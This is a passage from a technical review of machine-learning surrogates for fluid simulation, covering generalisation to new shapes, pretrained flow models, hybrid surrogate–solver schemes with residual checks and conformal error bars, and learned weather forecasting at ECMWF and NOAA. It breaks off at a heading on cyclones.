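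The average hides large differences between shapes. The predicted vortices often stayed recognisable to the end for smooth bodies but were delayed and weakened for sharp-cornered ones. The error for the worst shapes could be ten times that for the best. The paper suggests that this is because the grid represents corners as small staircases and because the network's encoder shrinks the flow image 32-fold in each direction, which blurs the small vortices that corners produce.

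Giving the network 16 past states instead of one hardly reduced the velocity error after step 20, but it lowered the relative error in shedding frequency close behind the body from 23% to 19%. The training and test shapes came from a random split of the same three families, and the paper leaves shapes with sharper corners or different proportions to future work.

Earlier benchmarks covered narrower ranges of flow. *CFDBench* varied the boundary conditions, fluid properties and dimensions of four textbook flows. CylinderFlow, a common test for graph networks, contains cylinder wakes at a Reynolds number of about 100. In *ONE CYLinder*, Michel, Campos and colleagues (2026) simulated 150 cylinders of different sizes and positions at three viscosities. They trained a separate graph transformer for each viscosity and tested it on 15 new cylinders in rollouts of 600 steps, or 120 seconds of flow.

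The table gives the root-mean-square errors of the version that also learned to conserve mass, with the inflow speed equal to 1. The rollout errors are averages over all the steps up to that point.

| Reynolds numbers | One step | 50 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–200 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.071 |
| 600–2,000 | 0.003 | 0.021 | 0.133 |
| 6,000–20,000 | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.170 |

None of these models diverged, which is a clear improvement on graph networks that become unstable after 20 steps. The predicted wakes kept their overall structure, and the predicted drag and lift changed from one cylinder to another much as they did in the solver's results. The main errors were in the timing and strength of the oscillations. Lift depends closely on both, so it was less accurate than drag at the highest Reynolds numbers. A second network could generate the first state from the boundary conditions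 alone without making the long rollouts worse, so a user doesn't need to run the solver to start a prediction.

These rollouts tested new cylinders within the range of Reynolds numbers used in training. Michel and colleagues write that a model trained on one range does not directly generalise to the others. The reference solutions are also limited, because every mesh has only about 1,750 points and is two-dimensional, while real cylinder wakes at Reynolds numbers in the thousands are three-dimensional.

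### New cars and wings

Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 network configurations in *CarBench*, some of which they trained on DrivAerNet++ and others they used pretrained. The networks predicted surface pressure on 1,154 unseen cars. The best had an average relative error of 13.6% and the worst 38%.

They then withheld a whole body type from the training data and retrained two of the better networks, Transolver and Transolver++, which had errors of 15% and 16% on the ordinary test.

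| Body type withheld | Cars in training | Cars in the test | Pressure error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notchbacks (separate boot) | 5,374 | 1,403 | 17% |
| Estatebacks (long roof, upright rear) | 5,388 | 1,386 | 22–24% |
| Fastbacks (sloping rear) | 2,231 | 5,332 | 49–50% |

The networks performed almost as well on unseen notchbacks as on the car types in their training data. Fastbacks may be harder because their sloping rear produces a different wake, but withholding them also removed more than half the training data. Elrefaie and colleagues point out that their experiment cannot separate these explanations. Every simulation used the same air speed.

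In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested five surrogates trained on DrivAerML on four other datasets, whose simulations differ in solver and turbulence model as well as shape. Without further training, the surrogates had pressure errors of 58% to 204%. The error exceeded 100% in nine of the 20 combinations of surrogate and dataset, so predicting zero pressure everywhere would have given a smaller error in those cases.

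The difference in air speed can't explain this error. Pressure grows roughly with the square of air speed, and one collection used 1 m/s where DrivAerML used 38.9 m/s. If the conversion between collections hadn't corrected for speed, those predictions would have been about 1,500 times too large. Some of the error may come from disagreement between the solvers.

Nerrise and colleagues next gave each surrogate ten simulations from the new collection. The table shows the results for Transolver, whose pressure error on DrivAerML was originally 4.2%.

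| New collection | Error without new data | Trained from scratch on ten | Pretrained, then trained on ten | DrivAerML error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerNet++ (cars) | 102% | 21.5% | 19.7% | 35.0% |
| SHIFT-SUV (sport utility vehicles) | 73% | 10.3% | 9.7% | 41.4% |
| AhmedML (simplified bodies) | 104% | 13.6% | 16.5% | 27.2% |
| WindsorML (simplified square-backed bodies) | 79% | 42.7% | 25.5% | 33.3% |

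Training on ten simulations helped a great deal, but pretraining beforehand often added no benefit. Across all five surrogates and both surface quantities, pressure and friction, the pretrained version beat the one trained from scratch in only 17 of 40 comparisons. Similarity of shape didn't predict when pretraining would help. The sport utility vehicles are closer in shape to the DrivAerML cars than the simplified bodies are, yet pretraining helped with them about as rarely. For one surrogate, pretraining lowered both surface errors on these vehicles but nearly tripled the error in drag, another failure that an average over the surface would hide.

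The extra training also made the surrogates much less accurate on the original cars. Nerrise and colleagues reduced this loss by mixing in old simulations of cars similar to the new ones and ignoring any update that would work against learning the new collection. For Transolver on DrivAerNet++, the error on the original cars was 9.6% instead of 35.0%, with no loss of accuracy on the new ones.

Results for wings can be much better when the new designs resemble the training set. *Ground-Wing* (2026) contains 770 simulations of wings close to the ground, and the best of six surrogates had average errors of 0.85% in lift and 0.89% in drag. Accuracy fell outside the training range, mainly in lift for wings with unusual drag and in drag for blended wing profiles. *High-Fidelity Aerostructural Dataset of Transonic Wings in Cruise Conditions* (2026) reports good predictions of surface friction on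 wings and operating conditions outside the training range, and illustrates them with individual examples.

Design work tends to push a surrogate towards unfamiliar shapes because an optimiser keeps changing the shape. In *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026), 99.6% of 3,405 aerofoils from optimisation runs were further from their nearest training shapes than 99% of the training aerofoils were. The paper uses a solver to correct the surrogate's predictions, as the next section discusses.

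### Large pretrained flow models

Pretraining on many kinds of flow might work better than pretraining on one collection of cars. *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (2025) presents a transformer trained on 1.8 terabytes of simulations, including shock waves, heat-driven flows and mixtures of fluids. The model infers the physics from recent states, without being given the equations. On the paper's test data, it outperformed earlier models of this kind by more than a factor of seven. The paper calls its predictions for physical systems absent from training "plausible", which is a weaker claim than saying they are accurate enough to replace a solver.

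*UniFluids* (2026) reports errors competitive with those of specialised networks on three unseen flows: shock waves, a shear layer rolling up into vortices, and a magnetised fluid. After further training on standard flow benchmarks in one, two and three dimensions, the pretrained model consistently beat the same network trained from scratch. Pretraining did better here than on the car collections, perhaps because the pretraining data were more varied. Yang, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design*, apply the same strategy to aircraft, pretraining on nearly 30,000 samples of varied wings and then training further on variants of a single design.

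Broad pretraining was not enough to predict the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, in which a heavy fluid sinks into a lighter one below it. In *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence* (2026), a pretrained model produced no physically meaningful evolution of this flow from either a simulated state or a laboratory measurement. After further training on simulated slices of the instability, it could also predict the flow from laboratory measurements, although it had not trained on any. The model had learned the missing dynamics from the simulations, and for this flow it transferred more easily from simulation to experiment than to unfamiliar physics.

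## Experiments with error checks and solver fallback

An engineer who applies a surrogate to a new flow has no reference solution to compare the prediction with. A hybrid solver can still check the prediction, for example by calculating how much it violates conservation of mass, and switch back to the CFD solver when the check fails. In experiments, this has kept simulations stable for thousands of steps, but running the CFD solver uses up much of the time that the surrogate saves.

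### Alternating between surrogate and solver

Jeon and colleagues built such a hybrid for the heated cavity, using their small cell-by-cell network. They called it RePIT, for residual-based physics-informed transfer learning. When the network ran alone, its mass residual jumped at around step 100, well before its predictions at the probe points visibly diverged. Alternating between network and solver prevented this divergence and was 1.9 times as fast as the solver alone. However, the researchers moved data between the two programs by hand. They also took the wall values from a complete solver run, which would not exist in real use.

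Baral, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *XRePIT*, automated the method and removed the need for that complete run. Their program works in a loop:

1. **Start with the solver.** OpenFOAM computes the first part of the simulation, and the network trains on three consecutive steps.
2. **Let the network take over.** It predicts one step after another from its own output, with the correct wall conditions imposed on its input.
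3. **Check every step.** The program computes the mass residual of the predicted velocity field and divides it by the residual of the last solver step used in the initial training.
4. **Stop at a threshold.** When this ratio exceeds a set value, usually 5, the rollout ends.
5. **Run the solver briefly.** The program adjusts the flow through the cell faces so that mass balances, and OpenFOAM computes ten steps from there.
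6. **Retrain.** The network makes two training passes over the last three of those solver steps, and the loop returns to step 2.

In two dimensions, the mass residual over $N$ cells is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum \left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial v}{\partial y}\right)^2 ,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical velocities. The expression in brackets is the net outflow from a point, which should be close to zero because the density of the air hardly changes. Since the outflow is squared, a threshold of 5 lets the typical imbalance grow by a factor of about 2.2.

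Without the solver, the network's residual grew by more than five orders of magnitude in 1,000 steps, and the temperature field became visibly distorted. The hybrid of network and solver stayed stable for 10,000 steps, or 100 seconds of flow. The solver computed about a third of those steps, and the network's rollouts between solver bursts averaged only 19 steps. Rollouts were shorter while the flow was changing quickly and longer once it had settled.

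The hybrid's average error was 0.15 K in temperature and 0.008 m/s in velocity. The relative $L_2$ errors were 0.08% and 30%. The temperature percentage is tiny partly because the error is divided by an absolute temperature of about 300 K. The root-mean-square error of 0.25 K is 1.3% of the temperature difference between the walls. The velocity percentage is large partly because most of the air in the cavity barely moves, so the error is divided by a small number. Baral and colleagues note that the hybrid followed the solver closely at six points in the moving layers along the walls.

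Although the hybrid remained stable for 10,000 steps, its largest temperature error in any cell averaged 1.6 K over the run, four times the 0.4 K tolerance used for the ten-step result for image-based networks. The largest velocity error averaged 0.067 m/s, in a flow whose wall layers move at roughly 0.1 m/s. Typical temperature errors were 0.5 to 1 K, which Baral and colleagues compare with the 1 to 2 K uncertainty of a thermocouple. That accuracy may be good enough for monitoring.

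The solver bursts restore the balance of mass but can't undo the accumulated error, because each burst starts from the network's last state, which already contains that error. In the cavity, the fixed wall temperatures probably pull the flow back towards the same long-term pattern, which would keep the error bounded. In a chaotic flow, the same loop could remain stable while following a different path from the reference solution.

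Baral and colleagues also raised the temperature difference between the walls from 19.6 K to 39.6 K and 59.6 K, starting each run with the network trained on the original cavity. The errors rose at first, then levelled off as the network retrained on solver output. At the 39.6 K difference, the average temperature error was 0.29 K and the relative velocity error was again about 29%. The hybrid can therefore adapt to new wall temperatures, but only because the solver keeps supplying data from the new flow.

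### How the reliable horizon limits the speed-up

The length of each rollout largely determines how much time the hybrid saves. Suppose each cycle has $c$ solver steps and $m$ surrogate steps. If a solver step takes $t_{\text{CFD}}$, a surrogate step $t_{\text{ML}}$ and one round of retraining $t_{\text{update}}$, the speed-up is

$$\frac{(c+m)\,t_{\text{CFD}}}{c\,t_{\text{CFD}} + m\,t_{\text{ML}} + t_{\text{update}}}.$$

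For the cavity, $c = 10$ and $m = 19.19$ on average. A solver step takes 0.42 s, a network step 0.026 s and retraining 1.30 s. The formula then gives a speed-up of 2.04, as Baral and colleagues report. The network is 16 times as fast as the solver per step, but the solver burst and retraining still take up most of each cycle. If the network took no time, the speed-up would rise only to 2.2.

Longer rollouts would help much more. With the same timings, 10 surrogate steps per cycle give a speed-up of about 1.5, 100 give 5.7 and 1,000 give 13.5. The speed-up cannot exceed $t_{\text{CFD}}/t_{\text{ML}}$, or about 16. The hybrid is slower than the solver alone if rollouts average fewer than 3.3 steps, because retraining then takes more time than the surrogate saves.

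The simplest way to lengthen the rollouts is to tolerate a larger residual. The table shows how this affected accuracy with two and with ten retraining passes per cycle.

| Residual threshold | Retraining passes | Steps per rollout | Speed-up | Average temperature error | Relative velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 19 | 2.04 | 0.15 K | 30% |
| 10 | 2 | 24 | 2.36 | 0.17 K | 34% |
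| 100 | 2 | 49 | 3.68 | 0.35 K | 56% |
| 5 | 10 | 23 | 1.21 | 0.11 K | 21% |
| 10 | 10 | 28 | 1.45 | 0.14 K | 28% |
| 100 | 10 | 53 | 2.29 | 0.30 K | 59% |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 100 increased the speed-up to 3.68 but roughly doubled both errors. More retraining made the hybrid more accurate at a threshold of 5, but took up most of the time saved. At a threshold of 100, more retraining did not improve the velocity predictions. Baral and colleagues suggest this was because the network was fitting solver steps that had started from a badly wrong state.

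A more accurate network can also make the hybrid slower. Replacing the basic network with a version of the Fourier neural operator reduced the errors, but each surrogate step took 0.112 s instead of 0.026 s, and the speed-up dropped to 1.44.

In a three-dimensional cavity with two million cells, the hybrid was 2.91 times as fast as the solver over 2,000 steps. It reproduced the main currents, but its vortices were more fragmented than the solver's. The speed-up depends heavily on the hardware, since the solver ran on one processor core and the network on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Baral and colleagues justify using one core by reporting that a solver step took 22.8 s on one core and about 160 s on several. But they measured this in bursts of ten steps, each with its own start-up and file handling, and they accept that an ordinary, uninterrupted simulation would run well in parallel.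 If several cores made that simulation three times as fast, the hybrid would no longer be faster than the solver.

### The residual as a warning signal

The hybrid also depends on the mass residual rising when the prediction goes wrong. It may not, because a field can conserve mass and still be wrong. Air at rest, for example, has a mass residual of zero, and the formula does not include temperature. In the turbulence experiments of *Staying on the Attractor*, forcing every prediction to conserve mass barely delayed the blow-up.

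In the cavity, the mass residual did work as an error signal. When the network ran alone, this residual rose earlier and more steeply than those for momentum and energy. In the hybrid runs, checking mass alone kept all three residuals within bounds for 10,000 steps. Baral and colleagues limit this claim to buoyancy-driven flow of the kind they tested. They expect that in turbulent or reacting flows, momentum or energy could fail to balance while mass still does, and they suggest checking several residuals there.

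In *NeuroForge*, Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026) tested a fuller residual on steady flow around aerofoils. It combines the mass and momentum imbalances calculated from the predicted velocity, pressure and turbulent viscosity. They tried using it to rank predictions by likely error, to correct them, and to decide whether to accept a correction. The data were 1,000 RANS simulations, 200 of them for testing.

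The residual was useful for ranking predictions by error. With the Transolver network, its rank correlation with the true error averaged 0.61 over five training runs. The correlation was about 0.40 for a Fourier-type network and 0.85 for a graph network. Jabbary and Ghanavati attribute the graph network's result partly to its wide range of errors. On a second dataset, of slow flow past circles, squares and diamonds, the correlation was 0.77.

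Users can apply such a ranking to send the most doubtful cases to the solver. When a case from the tenth with the largest errors was compared with one from the rest, the residual was higher for the worse case 87% of the time. Disagreement among five separately trained networks identified the worse case 89% of the time, and the two signals together did so 91% of the time. Rejecting the 10% of cases with the highest residuals achieved 67% of the error reduction possible with perfect knowledge of the errors. Adding the disagreement signal raised this to 91%. The residual takes about a millisecond to compute, whereas the disagreement signal requires running five networks.

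Within a single flow field, the residual was a poor guide to which cells were wrong, with a rank correlation of only about 0.2. The check also leaves out the cells next to the surface, where errors tend to concentrate. At angles of attack outside the Fourier-type network's training range, the correlation between its residual and its error fell to 0.31. The correlation was 0.75 after a second network corrected the predictions.

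Jabbary and Ghanavati applied a learned corrector repeatedly to the Fourier-type network's predictions. After three rounds, the squared error in horizontal velocity had fallen from 3.92 to 2.29, while the residual had risen from 0.11 to 0.54. The residual therefore failed as a target for correction, because a method that tried to reduce it would have moved these predictions in the wrong direction.

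The reason is that the reference solution itself has a residual when measured this way. The solver computed it on a fine mesh, but the check uses a 128 × 128 grid, which is too coarse for the thin layer of air along the surface, and it omits one of the viscous terms. If $u^*$ is the reference solution and $\hat u$ a prediction close to it, then

$$R(\hat u) \approx r^* + A(\hat u - u^*),$$

where $r^*$ is the residual of the reference solution and the matrix $A$ describes how errors change the residual. For large errors, the second term dominates and the residual is a good warning. For small errors, $r^*$ dominates and reducing the residual may increase the error. On the test cases, the average size of $r^*$ was 0.19, while a uniform stream that ignored the aerofoil had a residual of exactly zero. Some errors also have no effect on the residual, such as adding the same amount to the pressure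 everywhere.

(The cavity hybrid partly avoids this problem by dividing its residual by that of a solver step. It also uses the residual only to decide when to stop.)

In the third role, the program accepts a correction only if it does not increase the residual. If the full correction fails this test, the program halves it and tries again, up to four times. Over 600 trials with the Transolver network, the program accepted the full correction about half the time and a smaller one in nearly all the rest, rejecting only one case. The accepted corrections reduced the true error in 89% of cases, by a median of 5.8%. It is unclear how much of this improvement is due to the test, because the corrector had trained on reference solutions and reduced average errors even without the test.

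### Error bars from held-out cases

A residual can rank predictions, but it doesn't give the size of the error in metres per second. Conformal prediction does this by turning errors on held-out cases into an interval around each new prediction. The user first runs the surrogate on $n$ calibration cases with known answers $y_i$ and computes a score for each,

$$s_i = \frac{|\hat y_i - y_i|}{\sigma_i},$$

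where $\sigma_i$ is the surrogate's own estimate of its uncertainty. To obtain an interval with coverage $1-\alpha$, meaning that it should contain the right answer with that probability, the user sorts the scores and takes the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. If this score is $q$, the interval for a new case is $\hat y \pm q\sigma$.

The method requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. With $n$ calibration cases, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. If $n$ is 19, the new score has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so an interval based on the largest calibration score has 95% coverage. If $n$ is 18, that chance rises to 1 in 19, or 5.3%, and no finite interval can guarantee 95% coverage. A 95% interval therefore needs at least 19 calibration cases, and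 a 99% interval needs at least 99.

Nineteen calibration cases are the bare minimum. The 95% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn, so the coverage from a particular set can be lower. With 19 independent cases, the chance that the true coverage is below 90% is $0.9^{19}$, or about one in seven.

Future states of a simulation easily break exchangeability, because rollout errors usually grow. In the heated cavity, many errors grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so an interval calibrated on the first 50 steps would be about half as wide as needed at step 100. Neighbouring snapshots of one run are also not independent, so 19 of them don't count as 19 cases. An engineer could instead calibrate on whole simulations, scoring each by its largest error over the period of interest. For the slurry film under a silicon wafer, 19 simulations at 11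 hours each would take about 209 hours of solver time. Even then, the guarantee would not extend to a new shape or a flow speed outside the range of the calibration cases.

Jabbary and Ghanavati measured the coverage of such intervals on the aerofoils, with a target coverage of 90%. They calibrated the intervals on 100 of the test simulations and tested them on the other 100, using the disagreement among five Transolver networks as the uncertainty estimate. The intervals contained the correct pressure in 91.5% of grid cells. When they redrew the split 20 times, the average was 89.9%.

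Intervals can have correct coverage without being informative. Estimating the uncertainty from a single Transolver by randomly switching off parts of it again gave 90% coverage. But the estimates were so close to zero that $q$ had to be more than a billion, and the resulting intervals had nearly the same width everywhere, so a user could not tell from them which predictions were doubtful.

Jabbary and Ghanavati also calibrated intervals on ordinary cases and applied them to Reynolds numbers and angles of attack outside the training range. Coverage stayed between 90% and 94% for velocity and pressure. The network's uncertainty estimate grew along with its errors, but Jabbary and Ghanavati stress that this is not guaranteed elsewhere.

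In a smaller experiment, intervals calibrated on a network's raw predictions were applied to the same network's corrected predictions, which had a different pattern of errors. Coverage for pressure fell from 86% to 78%. Recalibrating on corrected predictions raised it to 83%, still below the 90% target. These figures are rough, since only 15 cases were used for calibration and 15 for testing. Coverage also varied widely between aerofoils, with a standard deviation of 15 to 23 percentage points, so intervals that contain the true value in 90% of cells on average can still miss it over much of a particular flow.

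### Measuring distance from the training data

Since a distribution shift can invalidate error bars, some hybrids try to detect the shift. In *Accelerating Incompressible CFD with Latent-Space Neural ODEs*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Claeys (2026) did this for the two-dimensional wake behind a cylinder at a Reynolds number of 2,500. An autoencoder compresses each velocity field into a code of 16 numbers, and a second network predicts how the code changes over time. At each step, the program measures the distance from the predicted code to its nearest neighbours among the training codes. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the program rejects the prediction and the solver takes over until the flow has settled again. Repeated rejections trigger retraining.

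Within the range of its training data, the hybrid recovered the average drag to within 0.64% on the finer of two grids. Its lift fluctuations were off by about 7% because the oscillation weakened during rollouts.

A rollout was about 85 times as fast as the solver for the same period of flow, but the whole loop was only 1.48 times as fast on the coarser grid and just over twice as fast on the finer one. The cavity case had the same limit. If switching took no time, a speed-up of 1.48 would mean that the network covered only about a third of the simulation.

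Even this gain disappeared when Claeys included training time, because the networks train during the simulation they are meant to accelerate. On the coarser grid, the speed-up fell to about 0.07, making the hybrid some 14 times slower than the solver alone. A shorter training schedule raised the speed-up to 0.62 on the finer grid, where the hybrid was still slower than the solver. Reusing the trained networks in further simulations would spread the training time over more runs, provided those flows were similar enough.

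At a Reynolds number of 5,000, outside the training range, force errors approached 9%, although the time-averaged flow remained accurate. Claeys traced these errors to the autoencoder, which smoothed out rapid fluctuations near the cylinder. A distance check on the 16-number code can't detect this lost detail. It would also miss a rollout that had the right pattern of vortices at the wrong moment, because its code could be very close to one in the training set.

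### Starting the solver from a prediction

For steady flows, the solver can check every answer by finishing the calculation itself. The surrogate then supplies only the starting guess. *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* uses this approach for aerofoils and wings at close to the speed of sound. The solver looks for a state $U$ with $R(U) = 0$ by Newton's method. At each iteration, it approximates the equations by linear ones, solves

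$$J s = -R(U)$$

for the correction $s$, and adds all or part of $s$ to $U$. Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the residual. Newton's method converges very quickly near the solution but can stall or diverge from a poor starting guess, and solvers normally start from a uniform stream.

The test covered 16,399 flows around aerofoils from optimisation runs, and nearly all of these aerofoils were unlike the training shapes. With solver time limited to 12 seconds, the hybrid reduced the residual to $10^{-8}$ of its uniform-stream value in 96.75% of cases. The median squared error relative to the reference solution fell from $2.5\times10^{-5}$ for the surrogate alone to about $10^{-11}$. In a timed comparison of 200 flows, the median solver time was 5.8 times lower than with a uniform start.

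The comparison also included a lookup table, which started the solver from the most similar flow in the training set. The solver then took 9.2 s to reach the target, compared with 10.1 s from a uniform start and 1.8 s from the surrogate's prediction. The surrogate was therefore doing more than reproducing its nearest training case.

The same experiments give another reason not to treat the residual as a measure of error. The researchers started an ordinary solver from a uniform stream and ran it until its residual was as low as that of the surrogate's prediction. At that point, the squared error of the solver's unfinished field was about 40 times the surrogate's.

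533 cases did not converge within the time limit, and convergence became harder as the shapes grew less like the training set. When a calculation stalled early, the program could use the surrogate to make a new prediction from the current state. It did this in 812 cases, which raised their convergence rate from 71% to 85%. A failure to converge is visible because the solver reports it, unlike a bad stand-alone prediction.

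On wings with about 3.5 million cells, the hybrid converged in all but four of 1,085 cases. In 60 timed pairs where both methods converged, the median speed-up was 5.2. The solver used 16 processor cores for both methods, which makes the comparison fairer than in the cavity study, where it used one.

Two design optimisation tasks show the errors a surrogate can make without the solver's correction. The first was to design a thin aerofoil for a Mars drone, a task far outside the training data. The surrogate alone predicted negative drag for one candidate, which is physically impossible, and only four of its six optimisation runs produced an acceptable design, compared with all six hybrid runs. The second task was to reduce drag near the speed of sound. A solver check showed that a candidate accepted by the surrogate alone narrowly violated the limit on pitching moment.

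The hybrid completed that second task 6.7 times as fast as the solver alone and found designs with practically the same drag. A faster version used the surrogate to rank 32 candidates in each generation and corrected only the best four. It was 17.3 times as fast as the solver alone, but its designs had 2.7 counts more drag than those found with full correction (one count is 0.0001 in the drag coefficient).

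These speed-ups don't count the time spent solving the roughly 90,000 flows used for training. If each took as long as a typical test case, saving about 8.3 s per query would make up for that time only after about 110,000 queries. With about 1,000 training flows, the median solver time was 2.9 s instead of 1.8 s, but only about 1,400 queries would be needed. The less accurate surrogate could easily be the better choice for a single design project.

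## Weather forecasting: surrogates in daily operation

Learned weather models have the largest record of any flow surrogates in predicting real future states. Forecasting centres run them several times a day alongside physics-based weather models, which are in effect CFD solvers for the atmosphere. The centres can check every forecast against measurements within days.

Most of these surrogates train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining a physics-based model with observations. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead, and longer forecasts are rollouts. A common training period is 1979 to 2017, which at four states a day gives about 57,000 states, compared with 800 for the image-based networks for the heated cavity.

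Researchers then test the models on later years, which is another test on held-out future states. This kind of test suits weather better than engineering, because forecasters always predict the same atmosphere, over the same mountains and oceans.

### Restarting from observations

Each forecast starts from an analysis, the forecasting centre's best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF combines a previous short-term forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations. This gives its learned model a new starting state every six hours, so the new forecast doesn't inherit the errors that built up in the last rollout. The model advances six hours per step, so a one-day forecast takes four steps and a ten-day forecast takes 40.

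Restarting the model does not make its forecasts reliable further ahead. The last days of a two-week forecast may still be poor, but newer forecasts will replace them before those days arrive.

Physics-based systems still supply the starting state for learned forecasts. ECMWF's learned ensemble uses the same initial condition as the control run of its physics-based model, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) starts its learned ensemble from its physics-based ensemble. These surrogates have replaced the forecasting step but not the process that corrects forecasts with observations, although the first models that forecast directly from observations now exist.

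### What the centres run in late 2026

| Centre | Learned system | Operational since | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | AIFS Single | February 2025 | One forecast |
| ECMWF | AIFS ENS | July 2025 | An ensemble of 51 forecasts |
| NOAA | AIGFS | December 2025 | One forecast |
| NOAA | AIGEFS | December 2025 | An ensemble |
| NOAA | HGEFS | December 2025 | AIGEFS combined with the physics-based ensemble |

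(An ensemble is a set of forecasts with slight variations, whose spread indicates the uncertainty.)

ECMWF and NOAA both still run physics-based models. ECMWF introduced its learned ensemble to run "side by side" with the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025). It upgraded both kinds of model on 12 May 2026 and plans to keep developing them together, with a third version of AIFS tentatively scheduled for the last quarter of the year (ECMWF, 2026). NOAA's hybrid ensemble can't run without the physics-based one.

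The May upgrade was also a distribution shift, because it changed the starting states that AIFS receives. ECMWF prepared by training AIFS further on prototype data from the new system. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that the retrained version had some worse scores than the old one when the old version was started from and compared with the old analyses, and the retrained version with the new ones. When both versions used the new analyses, the retrained one did better. ECMWF attributes one remaining weakness to a shortage of training data on winter sea ice. It expects to need a new AIFS version at most future upgrades of the physics-based model.

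### Average skill

Learned models clearly lead on average scores. ECMWF (2025) reports gains of up to 20% for its learned ensemble, including in surface temperature, although the ensemble's grid is coarser than the physics-based model's (about 31 km, compared with 9 km). According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), NOAA's learned ensemble stays skilful 18 to 24 hours longer than its physics-based one, and a hybrid of the two outperforms both. TechSpot reports that a 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart, excluding training.

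An independent comparison also found lower errors in learned models. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts of surface temperature over land in 2022 from two Google DeepMind learned ensembles, GenCast and FGN, and from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Their main score compares the whole range of predicted temperatures with the outcome. Three days ahead, FGN's error was 25% lower than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 17% lower. A simple statistical correction fitted to past forecasts cut the physics-based ensemble's error by 14%, so more than half of FGN's lead came from errors that are easy to correct.

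### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Rare events hardly affect such averages. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi on values more extreme than any from 1979–2017 for the same place and month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can contribute thousands.

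Over the whole year, the learned models mostly beat HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. But for record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors at almost all lead times, and its advantage was largest in short forecasts. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record, as if the predictions had a soft cap near the most extreme training value. The results for 2018 were similar.

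Scoring only the records that occurred penalises a missed record but not a false alarm, so it favours models that predict extremes too often. Forecasters call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the problem and added other tests. In one, they varied the threshold for predicting a record, and HRES caught more records than GraphCast at any given share of correct warnings.

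Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later studied how much the choice of score matters. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, they counted misses and false alarms in forecasts for 2022, one to ten days ahead. The table gives their results for heat records.

| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that did not occur | Records predicted per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
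| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES did best on a score that ignores false alarms, but at longer lead times it did worse than all the learned models on a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. After statistical correction, the models contained about the same amount of information about records, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. The better choice for a warning service therefore depends on whether a missed heatwave or a false alarm does more harm.

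Wessel and colleagues, who are university researchers rather than developers of these models, argue that comparing networks like GraphCast with HRES confuses the type of forecast with its quality. Training on squared error favours blurred forecasts, so such a network averages over the possible outcomes, while HRES computes just one of them.

This can't be the whole explanation. If HRES were a random draw from the same range of outcomes that the network averages, it would fall short of observed records by just as much on average, and its root-mean-square error would be larger. HRES must therefore have had another advantage. Overprediction may explain part of that advantage for heat, and its finer grid may also help. The analyses used to score HRES also come from the same physics-based system as its forecasts.

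Comparing ensembles avoids the problem, because both kinds of model then predict a range of outcomes. Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts of heat records three days ahead with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not). FGN scored 24% better than the physics-based ensemble, and GenCast scored 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for FGN. The statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's share to 9% to 16%, but improved its Brier score by only 14%.

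These results also depend on which dataset is used as the reference. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analyses contain 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. The two learned ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble when scored against the operational analyses, on which both had trained. Against ERA5 this advantage largely disappeared, and at some lead times the physics-based ensemble did better on records. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles again did better, by 7% to 19% on the Brier score, although they still missed about half the station records entirely.

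Zhang and colleagues had expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather, since they train on the same history. For heat in 2022, the learned ensembles did no worse than the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues did not test wind or rain, and they don't rule out a limit on how far learned ensembles can extrapolate.

### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

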